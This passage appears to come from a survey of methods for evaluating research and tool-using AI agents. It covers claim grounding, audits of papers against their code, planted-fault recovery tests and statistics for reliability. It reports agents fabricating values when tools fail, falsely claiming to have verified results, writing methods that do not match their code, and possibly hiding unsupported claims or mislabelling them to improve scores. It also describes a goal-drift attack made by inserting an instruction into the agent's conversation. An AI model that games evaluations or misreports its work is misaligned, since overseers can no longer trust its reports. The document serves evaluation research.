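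These numbers depend on which claims the evaluator includes. If an agent deletes its unsupported claims just before submitting, the report may contain only grounded claims, even though the deleted ones could have guided its work for hours. The count should include deleted claims, with their lags censored at the time of deletion. It should also include claims in plans, journals and commit messages. Otherwise, an agent that writes its whole report in the last hour, with all the evidence already open, would have no lags, even if it had relied on unsupported ideas throughout the run.

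A long lag can also have different causes. If the experiment that supports claim B finished only at 8:40, the agent had to wait 280 minutes for the results and took another 20 to look at them. If the results had been in the folder since 3:30, the whole lag was avoidable. The log records when the results appeared and when the agent looked at them, so evaluators can report the wait for evidence separately from the delay in checking it. The time a grounded claim spends out of date because of a later change counts as repair latency instead.

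Evaluators can also measure timing by how much information the agent has gathered. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, plots the share of cases in which an agent takes its first action after at most $k$ requests for information. A similar count for research agents would show how many sources an agent had opened before it wrote its first conclusion, but not whether they were the right sources.

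### Checks on the finished product

Most existing measures of grounding, including the hallucination counts for YouRA, apply to finished papers. Some benchmarks outside research also use the log. *EVIDENT* (2026), which tests agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports three increasingly strict success rates. The first is the share of tasks the agent completed. The second also requires that the necessary evidence appeared during the run, and the third also requires that the final claims don't go beyond that evidence. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of faults in data, flags a correct answer without enough evidence as a lucky guess.

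Both benchmarks judge the final answer. Research agents make claims throughout the run, so the share of claims grounded when written can differ from the share grounded at the end. If an agent makes all its claims at the very end, the two shares are equal and measuring timing separately adds nothing.

#### The Auditable Autonomous Research standard

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose a standard for agents that write scientific reports. The agent has to keep a graph that leads from its sources through its reasoning steps to its claims. The standard then uses four measures:

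- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent detects and reports.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

The formula for soundness is

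$$PSnd = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(c,s)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbf{1}\left[v(c,s) > \tau\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all pairs $(c,s)$ in which claim $c$ cites retrieved source $s$, $v(c,s)$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly $s$ implies $c$, and $\tau$ is a threshold that depends on the field.

In the example run, coverage would be two thirds. Soundness would be a perfect 1, because the formula leaves out the citation for claim C, whose source the agent never retrieved. An agent that cites from memory could therefore score well on soundness, so evaluators have to read the two measures together.

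Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the standard with an invented example about language models that look up documents before answering. In one version, an agent goes straight from four sources to three claims, only one of which has valid support. Coverage is 0.33, soundness is 0.25, and the agent reports none of the conflicts between its sources. In the other version, the agent records its reasoning and scores 1 on all three measures. The example shows how to calculate the scores, but the paper doesn't present measurements from real agents.

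The team argues that checks should run while the agent is still putting its conclusions together, because later checks can't stop errors from building up. Yet none of the four measures includes the time a claim gained its support. The proposed graph has timestamps for sources but not for claims, so evaluators would need to add one to each claim before they could calculate a lag.

#### EviGraph's two rates

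Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EviGraph*, built a research agent around a similar graph, which links a problem to a gap in earlier work, a hypothesis, an experiment, a finding and a claim. An inspector looks for weak links, and the agent redoes the weak item and everything that depends on it. In one run, the gap concerned overcomplicated classifiers, but the hypothesis was about a language model's attention patterns. The experiment had run without errors, so only the inspector's comparison of the two revealed the mismatch. The agent then replaced the hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim.

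The team measured two rates on the finished papers:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{claims that the run supports}}{\text{all extracted claims}} \qquad \text{EDC} = \frac{\text{reported values that match the execution records}}{\text{all reported experimental values}}$$

CSR stands for Claim Support Rate and EDC for Experimental Data Consistency. A language model extracted the claims from each paper. EviGraph and two other systems, all using the same language model, worked on 45 research tasks from two benchmarks.

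| System | Claim Support Rate | Experimental Data Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| EviGraph | 37.9% | 87.7% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27.0% | 53.0% |
| NanoResearch | 14.4% | 96.2% |

NanoResearch copied its numbers most accurately but had the lowest share of supported claims. Accurately copied numbers are therefore weak evidence that the conclusions drawn from them are supported.

EviGraph's 37.9% is surprisingly low, since the system is supposed to start writing only when every claim in its graph has a valid chain of evidence. Ren and colleagues explain that the extraction step also picks up broad or implicit claims that are hard to trace to the run, which lowers the rate for every system. This is probably part of the reason, but the writing step may also add claims that were never in the graph. The published rates can't separate the two explanations. Extracting a sample of claims by hand would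 help settle this.

#### Comparing papers with their code

ReAgent, the auditing system in *Beyond the Text*, compares papers written by agents with the accompanying code. It turns each claim into a record of the method, dataset, settings and reported result. It then searches the code for a matching implementation, runs the relevant experiments and compares the results with those reported. In one case, a paper said that a particular way of adding features to the data reduced error from 0.183 to 0.154, but the code used another technique.

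The researchers started with 188 repositories from one automated research system and excluded 92, mostly because datasets or trained models were missing. They manually audited the remaining 96 and found at least one mismatch between the claims and the code in 28. The most common mismatches were a substantially different implementation (10 repositories) and leakage of test data or labels (7).

ReAgent's published accuracy and recall imply that it found 23 of the 28 faulty repositories but also flagged 16 sound ones. Its verdict on the code was correct for 78% of repositories, compared with 71% for calling every repository sound, which would have found no faults. ReAgent was right about both the code and the reproduced results in 70.8% of cases, twice as often as the general coding agent Codex with the same language model (35.4%). It also flagged seven of the eight repositories that reproduced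 their reported numbers despite a mismatch. ReAgent is useful for finding candidates for human review, but its verdict on a single paper is not reliable enough to use without that review.

ReAgent also gives experiments it can't run a separate label, "blocked". One paper reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent got only 30.66 because the file that should have held the trained model contained a web page. The lower score doesn't show that the claim was false, so grounding measures should keep such cases separate from contradicted claims.

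#### An audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other systems. All five used the same language model, and each wrote 15 papers on five computer-systems problems. The audit reran the submitted programs, looked up every reference and compared the described methods with the code. It left out the scores for one problem because they depend on the hardware.

| System | Scores that reproduced | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
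|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

Meng and colleagues designed both the audit and the system that ranked first in it, so the ranking calls for some caution. They also advise against comparing AI Scientist v2 with other systems on how well the code matches the method, because AI Scientist v2 was poorly suited to these tasks. When a score fails to reproduce, the claim isn't always unsupported. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs, for example, crashed in the audit because helper files were missing.

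The reasons for the failures are more informative than the ranking. AutoResearchClaw's writing stage worked from data about the experiments and had no access to the logic of the program it was describing, so its method descriptions could hardly have been grounded when written. AI Scientist v2 had evidence but often used the wrong piece. In one paper it reported a score of 25.39 from a side experiment, while the program it submitted scored 22.79. A check that only searched the logs for the number would have accepted this claim.

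### Checks during the run

#### Attaching the source while writing

ScientistOne comes closest to measuring the share of claims that are tied to evidence when they are written. Before drafting a paper, the system writes a summary in which every factual claim has a tag that points to a log line, score file, citation or test result. A program checks that the sources exist and that the main score is correct. A language model looks for overclaiming and contradictions, and the system revises the summary. After drafting the paper, the system checks each claim again.

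The team extracted 639 numerical claims from ScientistOne's 15 papers, and 627 of them (98.1%) matched the log line in their tag. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as a graphics card's memory size, which the program had mistaken for a result. The researchers checked by hand and found only two to four real mismatches.

However, the program accepts any number within 5% of the logged value, so it would accept the made-up 87.4 in Yin and colleagues' example, which differs from the logged 84.7 by only about 3%. A tolerance that allowed only for rounding would reject it.

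The 98.1% also applies only to numbers in the finished papers, which ScientistOne writes after its experiments have ended. It doesn't measure whether the ideas that guided those experiments were grounded at the time. Papers also make claims that aren't numbers. In the one case where its method description didn't match its code, ScientistOne described a search guided by a language model, but the program was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. ScientistOne also removes the tags from the final paper, so evaluators need the tagged version to measure when claims were tied to evidence.

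#### Deciding what an experiment has established

*From Trajectories to Evidence* (Zhuang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, where agents adapt published methods to the company's recommendation models. After the experiments, the framework determines which claims the agent may keep for later work, a step the researchers call trajectory-to-evidence conversion.

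An experiment counts as valid only if the code implements the proposed change, the run finishes, the comparison follows the agreed protocol, and the adapted method retains its central mechanism. The framework then groups experiments that tested the same change and assesses whether that change caused the result. It records a supported improvement as a "Repair" and a well-documented failure as a "Guard", which warns later agents, and it withholds everything else. Both records include the conditions under which the result applies.

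Of 14 candidate claims, eight became Repairs, one became a Guard, and five were withheld. One Repair is to normalise an unstable signal before a model's final layer. Removing this step lowered the average quality score from 0.653 to 0.543, where 0.5 is chance. The Guard concerns a component that stayed almost inactive through three attempts to fix it. One withheld claim was about starting some of a model's weights at a smaller value, which neither fixed the suspected problem nor noticeably changed the result.

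A claim supported by evidence may still not hold in other settings. The researchers tested recorded changes in five new settings where a prior review had judged them applicable. The changes helped in three settings, made no clear difference in one and did harm in one. These were single runs, so chance may have affected the results, but they show why a claim should state the conditions of the original experiment.

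The framework also checks proposals and code before passing them to the next step. Of 15 proposals, 11 passed on the first attempt and the other four passed within three more. The checks raised the code's completeness from 92% to 97%, but its agreement with the proposal rose only from 50% to 52%. The same language model wrote and checked the work, so Zhuang and colleagues warn that it may miss the same problems when checking as when writing. They don't report how long any claim remained unchecked.

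#### Finding where an unsupported claim took hold

Wang, Feng and colleagues examined when claims entered a run and what the agent did with them. They collected 2,790 runs by giving 465 questions to three models in two harnesses. They divided each run into spans, stretches of work with one local aim, such as searching or comparing candidates. Language models flagged possible errors, and seven experts checked them. Each expert spent over 300 hours on the project.

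A span counts as an error if the agent commits to a mistaken or unsupported claim, relies on one, or puts one into its answer. Failed searches, tentative hypotheses and mistakes the agent later corrects don't count by themselves. By this definition, 97.3% of runs with a wrong answer and 36.9% of runs with a right answer contained an error.

In one successful run, the agent had to identify a historian partly from seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. A helper agent reported a match, although the log contained no searches by it. The main agent accepted the report and claimed in its final answer that all the conditions had been independently verified. The answer was correct, but the log showed no basis for the claim of verification.

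Agents made errors in 60.5% of the spans where they made decisions, but in only 2.9% of those where they searched for information. This suggests that evaluators should concentrate on the points where an agent commits to a claim. Part of the difference follows from the definition, though, since a search rarely commits the agent to anything.

The team also built DRIFT, a system that automatically looks for these errors. (The name does not refer to goal drift.) It lists the important claims in a run and records where each one first appears, where the agent first relies on it, and which later spans use it. It then rates the support for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting, and marks the spans in which a poorly supported claim affected the answer.

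The researchers tested DRIFT on 1,000 of the runs with errors. The table compares how four language models performed alone and within DRIFT. The F1 score combines the share of flagged spans that were real errors with the share of real errors found. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the system identified the earliest error.

| Model | F1 alone | F1 with DRIFT | First-error accuracy alone | First-error accuracy with DRIFT |
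|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% |

DRIFT clearly improved error detection, but the four models using it still found the earliest error in fewer than a quarter of runs. Newer models have since replaced all four and may do better. Until those are tested, evaluators should determine the start of a grounding lag from commits and file-access records where they can, rather than from a language model's reading of the transcript.

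### Hypotheses that come before their evidence

Strictly requiring an agent to have evidence for a claim when it writes the claim would seem to forbid hypotheses. An agent that records its hypothesis before an experiment, which is good practice, would score worse than one that writes nothing until the results are in.

Agents should label hypotheses as such. An agent that writes "Deleting examples may work better than relabelling them, so test this next" is claiming only that the idea is worth testing, which needs no experimental result to support it. Lag for the stronger claim should be measured from when the agent states the idea as a fact or begins to treat it as settled. If the example agent had labelled claim B a hypothesis until it opened the evidence at 9:00, the lag for claim B would have been zero, and two of the three claims would have been grounded when written.

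Several systems already make this distinction. DRIFT labels claims as exploratory, tentative, consequential or finalised. EviGraph keeps hypotheses and findings in different parts of its graph. Its instructions require each hypothesis to include a result that would count against it and forbid the agent from describing a prediction as an observed finding. Yin and colleagues would allow a final claim without evidence only if the record contains a failed check or explicitly marks the claim as unsupported.

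Early hypotheses can also be useful. *Diviner* (2026) reports that its agent for diagnosing faults in large computer systems took a median of 7 minutes to produce its first useful hypothesis, with medium confidence, and about 15 to reach its final conclusion. A measure that counted the time to supporting evidence from the first hypothesis would penalise the agent for sharing its idea early.

An agent could label every claim a hypothesis and still build on it, so evaluators also have to check whether its next experiments could refute the claim or make sense only if the claim is true. In the example run, comparing deletion with relabelling would test claim B, but spending three hours finding the best number of examples to delete would take it for granted.

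An agent can reasonably rely on an untested idea when, for example, the test would take six hours and the next step only ten minutes. A long lag is more serious when a lot of work depends on the claim and the evidence would have been easy to check. Evaluators could report both the lag and the hours of work that relied on each claim before the agent grounded it.

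## Testing recovery with planted faults

Natural runs give limited evidence about recovery because evaluators can't control what goes wrong. Setbacks may be rare, as they were in Gemini 3.1 Pro's AutoLab runs, and the few mistakes that strong agents make may be harder to fix. Evaluators also often can't tell when a fault began, so they can't calculate detection latency.

Natural runs also make it hard to tell causes from effects. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of very long software tasks in which none of the 71 runs with a compaction succeeded, compared with 8.9% of those without one. Compaction may have caused the failures, or runs that were already going badly may have lasted long enough to need it.

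Evaluators can avoid these problems by planting a fault, that is, breaking something on purpose at a known time. Every agent then faces the same fault, and evaluators can run copies without the fault to see how the agent would have done.

### Choosing the fault

An evaluator has to choose the fault's type, timing, size and visibility. In a research run, a tool could fail, a data file could change, a new result could contradict an earlier one, or a note in the agent's files could contain an error. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) adds faults in reasoning, such as a suggestion that a correlation is causal.

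How visible a fault is makes a large difference to recovery. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford planted nine types of fault in 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services (*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, 2026). Four agents completed 2,100 runs with a fault. The table shows five of the nine types.

| Fault | Correct answer | Reported failure or gave no result | Made-up or wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
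| Incomplete or altered data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

In one run with incomplete data, the agent added up half the rows and reported a total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how agents fail depends more on the type of fault than on the model. However, fault type explained only 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model 3.8%, so most of the variation had other causes. A more controlled test, which changed only what the tool returned at a fixed point, gives better evidence that the returned content affects fabrication. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading data and 16.0% of runs with a refusal. *AgentCheck* (2026) also identifies silent data faults as the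 main weakness of the five agents it tested.

Evaluators also have to decide whether the fault should persist. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered the output of data-analysis tools but left the source tables intact. For example, a tool might return the right revenue figure with the wrong store's name. With a GPT model in three harnesses, this lowered success on 118 tasks by 26 to 39 percentage points. If only the first output was false, a second attempt helped even when the agent wasn't told to check anything. A one-off fault therefore can't distinguish an agent that checks its evidence from one that just repeats its work. When the fault persisted, some agents checked, received another false output and still adopted the wrong answer.

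The agent must also have a fair chance to discover the fault. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) accepts a planted fault only if the agent has a permitted way to see contrary evidence before it uses the false information. In one of its airline tasks, a tool reports that it has changed a flight but leaves the booking as it was. The agent can discover this by rereading the booking.

Finally, the test needs harmless changes, such as a reformatted file with the same contents. Without them, an agent that rewrites everything after any change could get a perfect repair score. NetArtifactBench includes valid claims among its planted inconsistencies for a similar reason. Kaynar and colleagues found that an early version of a monitor, a second model that reviews an agent's answers, rejected many correct answers. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

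### Running matched copies

To make matched copies, the evaluator saves the complete state of a run just before the fault, including the files, the conversation and the software environment. The agent then continues from this state several times with the fault and several times without it. The repetition is necessary because even runs with the same starting state and the same condition soon diverge.

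If $\bar s_{\text{clean}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{fault}}$ are the average scores without and with the fault, their difference is the damage it did. To test a recovery method, the evaluator adds a third group that has both the fault and the method, with average score $\bar s_{\text{rec}}$. The share of the damage that the method repaired is

$$R = \frac{\bar s_{\text{rec}} - \bar s_{\text{fault}}}{\bar s_{\text{clean}} - \bar s_{\text{fault}}}$$

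In Kaynar and colleagues' study, the agent never encountered the planted fault in 118 of the 2,100 runs. The incomplete-data fault was triggered in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for instance because the output had only one row. The 38.3% in the table includes all these runs, so it probably understates the fault's effect. If every fabricated answer came from the 223 runs in which the data changed, the rate would be 56%. It is safest to report results both for all runs and for affected runs, because agents partly determine which faults they encounter by choosing their tools.

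*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies a fixed probability of failure to each eligible tool step, so longer tasks tend to have more faults. At 1% per step, a research run with 92 such steps would have a 60% chance of at least one fault. Planting a single fault at a fixed point makes runs of different lengths easier to compare.

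### Deciding what counts as noticing and recovering

Evaluators should define both terms before they see any results. In *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026), agents explored published neuroscience studies by proposing experiments and reading the results, some of which were false. An agent counted as noticing a false result only if it repeated the study immediately. When asked outside the task whether the same results were valid, many models were right about half the time. Within the task, they sometimes noticed false results less often than this, which Cui interprets as a sign that critical judgement erodes over long interactions.

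However, the two rates aren't comparable. A model that guesses between "valid" and "invalid" will be right half the time, but an agent that repeats 10% of studies at random will catch only 10% of false results. An agent might also doubt a result and test it with a different study. A better measure would compare how often the agent repeats a study after a false result with how often it does so after a true one.

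He and colleagues also record when contrary evidence reached the agent. In the airline task, agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of these, they never saw the contrary evidence, in 27 they saw it only after using the false information, and in 17 they had seen it beforehand. Most of these failures therefore came from not looking for contrary evidence rather than from ignoring it.

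Of the 17 agents that saw the evidence first, 14 still accepted the false confirmation at the end, compared with one of the 27 that saw it later. The two groups consisted largely of different models, so this doesn't show that late evidence works better. An agent that corrects its belief also hasn't necessarily recovered, because it may realise that the flight never changed after it has already told the customer that it did.

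### Service failures in Claw-Eval

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) planted service failures in 161 everyday tasks, such as sorting email and coordinating calendars. Each call to a simulated service had a fixed chance of failing, from 0% to 60%. Of the failures, 35% were "too many requests" errors, 35% were server errors, and 30% were delays of two to four seconds.

The failures affected consistency much more than peak performance. As the failure rate rose from 0% to 60%, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once in three attempts fell only from about 81% to 77%, while the share it solved all three times fell from 70.8% to 56.5%. Among the three models in the main test, the largest drop in the share solved all three times was 24 points.

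The benchmark's robustness score is the fraction of failed tool types that later worked again. This mostly rewards persistence, because an agent that keeps repeating a failed call will usually get a perfect score. At the highest failure rate, 42% of calls return an error, so three calls in a row all fail only about 7% of the time. An agent that has no failures also gets a perfect score, a weakness the measure shares with Feedback Control.

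Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the failures they inject at random don't include faults of meaning, such as outdated data or contradictory outputs. They write those faults into individual tasks instead, because a retry would return the same outdated data. They leave injecting them at random to future work.

Results vary widely across these tasks. None of the 14 models passed any attempt at a task in which a to-do list has deadlines on days that the calendar shows as full. Two models passed all three attempts at a task in which an outdated help article recommends software that the company is replacing, and ten passed all three at a task with a wrongly disabled clean-up job. Ye and colleagues give no results for the same tasks without the faults, so it is unclear how many of the failures the faults caused.

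### Drift and rollback in AppWorld

El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues planted goal drift in an agent and then tried to reverse it in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (August 2026). They inserted an instruction for a different task into the agent's conversation in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps for email, music and payments.

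A separate recovery model then worked backwards from the suspected start of the drift, labelling each step as on or off task. Once it found several on-task steps in a row, it removed the conversation from the start of the drift onwards and let the agent continue. If the agent had changed anything in the apps, the model was supposed to alert a human instead.

In one test, the instruction appeared only once. In the other, it stayed in the environment, for example in an email the agent would read again, so the recovery model also had to write a warning. The table shows success rates on 40 tasks. The small recovery model was Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters), which the team had trained for this job.

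| Instruction | Agent | No drift | Drift, no recovery | Recovery by small model | Recovery by the agent's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears once | GPT-4o | 35.3% | 0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Remains | GPT-4o | 42.5% | 0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| Remains | GPT-4o mini | 20.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

By the formula above, the small model repaired 78%, 82% and 38% of the damage. The untrained version of Granite repaired none in the first test. Rollback clearly helped the GPT-4o agent, but the ranking of the recovery models is uncertain because they differed by only two to four tasks, at 2.5 points per task. The GPT-4o agent's success without drift differed by about three tasks between the two tests.

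The experiment also made recovery easier than it would be in a research run. The recovery model was told roughly where the drift had started, so the test didn't measure detection. The drifting agent had only read information and changed nothing, so removing part of the conversation was enough. In the example run, the detour into training speed left commits and changed files, which such a rollback wouldn't undo. The agent would also lose anything useful it had learned, as in Li and colleagues' memory-erasure test.

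### Replacing the agent's earlier work with a correct version

Evaluators can also repair the agent's earlier work instead of planting faults in it. If the agent then does better, its earlier work was holding it back. Peng and colleagues cite *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) as the most direct example. Seven models worked on 304 software bugs in 100 chains of related bugs, mostly three per chain. The program contained either correct fixes for all earlier bugs or the agent's own attempts. In both conditions, the agent started each bug with a fresh conversation.

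Average accuracy per bug was 58.9% from the correct state and 36.5% from the agent's own. Keeping the conversation from earlier bugs made almost no difference (36.9%). GPT-5.5's results on the chains of three bugs show how the gap grew:

| Earlier fixes | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| The agent's own | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

The first bug serves as a control. No earlier fixes exist at that point, so the two conditions should give the same result, and they nearly do. Later bugs aren't harder in themselves, since accuracy rises along the chain when the agent starts from the correct state. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the inherited code.

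It doesn't show what was wrong with that code or whether the agent noticed. Some reference fixes include changes not described in the bug report, and later tests may depend on them, so an agent could do everything it was asked and still fail a later bug. Jin and colleagues attribute 318 of 663 later failures to inherited code because the same agent had solved those bugs from the correct state. Some of these failures probably happened by chance, since agents often pass a task once and fail it the next time.

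#### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues warn that agents fail more often on long tasks even if nothing gets harder along the way. An agent that completes each of four stages 80% of the time should complete all four only $0.8^4 = 41\%$ of the time, provided the stages are independent. They propose comparing this prediction with what the agent achieves in one continuous run:

$$\Gamma_H = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}, \qquad P_{\text{expected}} = \prod_i q_i$$

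Here $q_i$ is the success rate at stage $i$ when the agent starts from a correct state. If the agent completes the whole task 10% of the time, this "horizon residual" is $\ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41$, so it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A value of 0 means the prediction was right.

The residual shows that something about the continuous run made it harder. To find out what, evaluators have to change one thing at a time, such as the conversation or the files. Peng and colleagues also advise fixing the stages, starting states and budgets beforehand, and checking whether the residual keeps the same sign under other reasonable choices.

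The residual is also a poor measure of recovery. In ChainSWE, agents solved every bug in a chain 20.0% of the time from correct states and 17.0% of the time from their own states. Using the first figure as a rough prediction gives a residual of only 0.16, despite the large gap in accuracy per bug. A chain with one failed fix counts as a failure whatever the agent does next, so the residual does not capture most of the cases where recovery matters. Accuracy on the bugs after a failed fix is more informative in those cases.

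### Limits of planted faults

Planted faults may differ from natural ones. The inserted instruction in AppWorld stopped the agent from completing any task, whereas natural drift can be gradual and partial. Agents also ignore contrary evidence naturally, as Fei and colleagues found in 60.8% of research runs, but a planted test can't show how often this happens in practice. Evaluators can make planted faults more realistic by copying errors from the logs of real runs.

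The agent may also detect that it is being tested, or become more careful after several strange results. Cui's agents generally repeated studies more often as the share of false results increased. Planting at most one fault per run, and none in many runs, would reduce this effect.

Recovery from a broken tool is also weak evidence about recovery from a wrong belief. A broken tool usually produces an error message, while an agent with a wrong belief may see nothing unusual for hours. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to make up a value, which lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. But when the data was incomplete, the rate went from 38% to 40%, because the instruction doesn't help an agent that hasn't noticed the gap. Evaluators should therefore report recovery separately for each type of fault.

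### A planted version of the script change

In the example run, the agent fixed its evaluation script at 5:00 and left four artifacts stale. To turn this into a controlled test, the evaluator could save the run just before the fix and continue it in three kinds of copy:

| Copy | What happens at 5:00 | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Real change | The harness installs a corrected script, which lowers the measured accuracy from 75% to 72% | Update the results table, figure, abstract and plan file |
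| Harmless change | The harness installs a script with new variable names but the same results | Check the script if necessary and leave the four artifacts alone |
| No change | Nothing | Continue the research |

In the first two copies, the agent receives the same message that the script has a new version, so it can't tell from the message whether the results have changed. It counts as noticing the real change when it compares the two scripts or their results and records a difference. It counts as recovered when a separate program confirms that all four artifacts agree with the new script. If the agent hasn't recovered by 12:00, the evaluator censors the repair latency at 420 minutes. In the harmless copy, rerunning the script is a sensible check, but changing a correct number is a needless repair. To test whether the agent notices without a prompt, the evaluator could leave out the message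 and let the change appear only in the commit history.

Ten copies of each kind would take 210 hours, because each copy covers only the last seven hours of the run. Suppose the agent revised the abstract's accuracy figure in seven of the ten copies with a real change and in three of the ten with a harmless one. The difference would be 40 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 80. More copies from the same saved state would narrow that interval, but the evaluator would need to plant the change in other runs to learn whether the agent responds the same way elsewhere.

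## Checking that process scores can be trusted

A process score can mislead even if the log is complete and the formula is correct. The run may contain too few events, the events may depend on each other, or one long delay may dominate an average. The judge that labels the events may also change, and an agent trained on the scores may learn to improve them without working any better. Even a sound score may be unrelated to the quality of the research.

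### Too few events

A run without setbacks contains no information about recovery, and the number of setbacks depends partly on how many checkpoints the agent saves. In Li and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 had almost the same rate of score drops per checkpoint, but Gemini saved far fewer checkpoints. If drops were independent and every run had its model's average number of checkpoints, about 83% of Gemini's runs and 33% of GLM's would contain no drops.

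When evaluators print the number of events next to each rate, readers can see how uncertain the rate is. If an agent recovers from three setbacks out of three, its true recovery rate could be as low as 29%, but with 30 out of 30 the lower limit is 88%. The usual standard error formula hides this difference because it gives zero in both cases. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that a standard error of zero doesn't prove that the agent always succeeds.

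### Events from the same run

Ten setbacks in one run are not ten independent observations. If the agent saved a clean copy of its best version early on, it can recover easily every time, and if it didn't, every recovery is harder. Suppose an agent had ten setbacks in each of four runs and recovered from 10, 9, 2 and 1 of them. The overall recovery rate is 22 out of 40, or 55%. If we treat the 40 setbacks as independent, the standard error is

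$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{40}} = 0.079$$

and the 95% confidence interval goes from about 40% to 70%. If we instead treat the runs as the independent units, the four rates are 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Their standard deviation is 0.47, so the standard error is $0.47/\sqrt{4} = 0.23$. With only four runs, the interval then covers everything from 0% to 100%.

Runs of the same task also depend on each other, because some tasks are easier than others. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

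$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{q}{N}\right)$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and $q$ is the average variance of a single pass-or-fail result within a task. More runs per task shrink only the second term.

In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, while grouping the runs by task gave 0.073. The formula predicts about 0.068 on average for this kind of simulation. Running each of the 20 tasks 100 times would lower that only to 0.065, but spreading the original 400 runs over 40 tasks would lower it to 0.050.

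The larger standard error applies to claims about tasks in general. An evaluator who cares only about these 20 tasks can ignore the differences between them, which leaves a standard error of 0.020. The pooled figure of 0.025 is therefore wrong for both purposes. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports the same problem in tests of code-writing models, where pooling overstated or understated the uncertainty by a factor of about two.

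One practical solution is to resample whole tasks. The evaluator draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the runs and events from each one, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If tasks share a design, the evaluator should resample the designs instead. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses 201 tasks built from 47 templates and treats only the templates as independent. But resampling can't make up for a small set of tasks. *AstronOS* (2026) resamples its ten tasks, keeping all three repetitions of each, but warns that ten tasks are too few to support claims about a wider population.

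### Why mean recovery times are unstable

Engineers who keep online services running have long tracked their mean time to recovery. In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), Davidovič used simulations to test whether this average can reveal an improvement, and concluded that it is poorly suited to making decisions or following trends.

In *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022) describes the simulation method and repeats it with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. It splits real incidents into two halves, shortens every incident in one half, and compares the mean durations. The mean appeared to get longer in about a third of the simulations, even though the incidents had been shortened. In another talk, *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash says the reduction was 10% and reports that only a company with thousands of incidents came close to detecting it.

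To see why this happens, suppose a research agent recovers from 90% of its setbacks in 20 minutes and from the other 10% in 400 minutes, so its true mean recovery time is 58 minutes. A sample of ten recoveries has a 35% chance of including no long ones, which gives a mean of 20 minutes, a 39% chance of including exactly one, which gives 58, and a 26% chance of including more, which gives at least 96. Suppose a new version of the agent recovers 10% faster from every setback. If we compare ten recoveries from each version, the new version will have the longer mean 34% of the time because its sample happened to include more of the long recoveries.

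The same instability can create false trends. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), a blog post, draws 25 simulated incidents per month from a single distribution with many short incidents and a few extremely long ones. The true mean is 15 minutes, but the monthly average starts below 5, rises to about 12, falls for several months and then jumps. A reader would probably think performance had improved and then suddenly worsened. The post offers no evidence that real incidents follow this exact distribution, although Nash's data are also heavily skewed.

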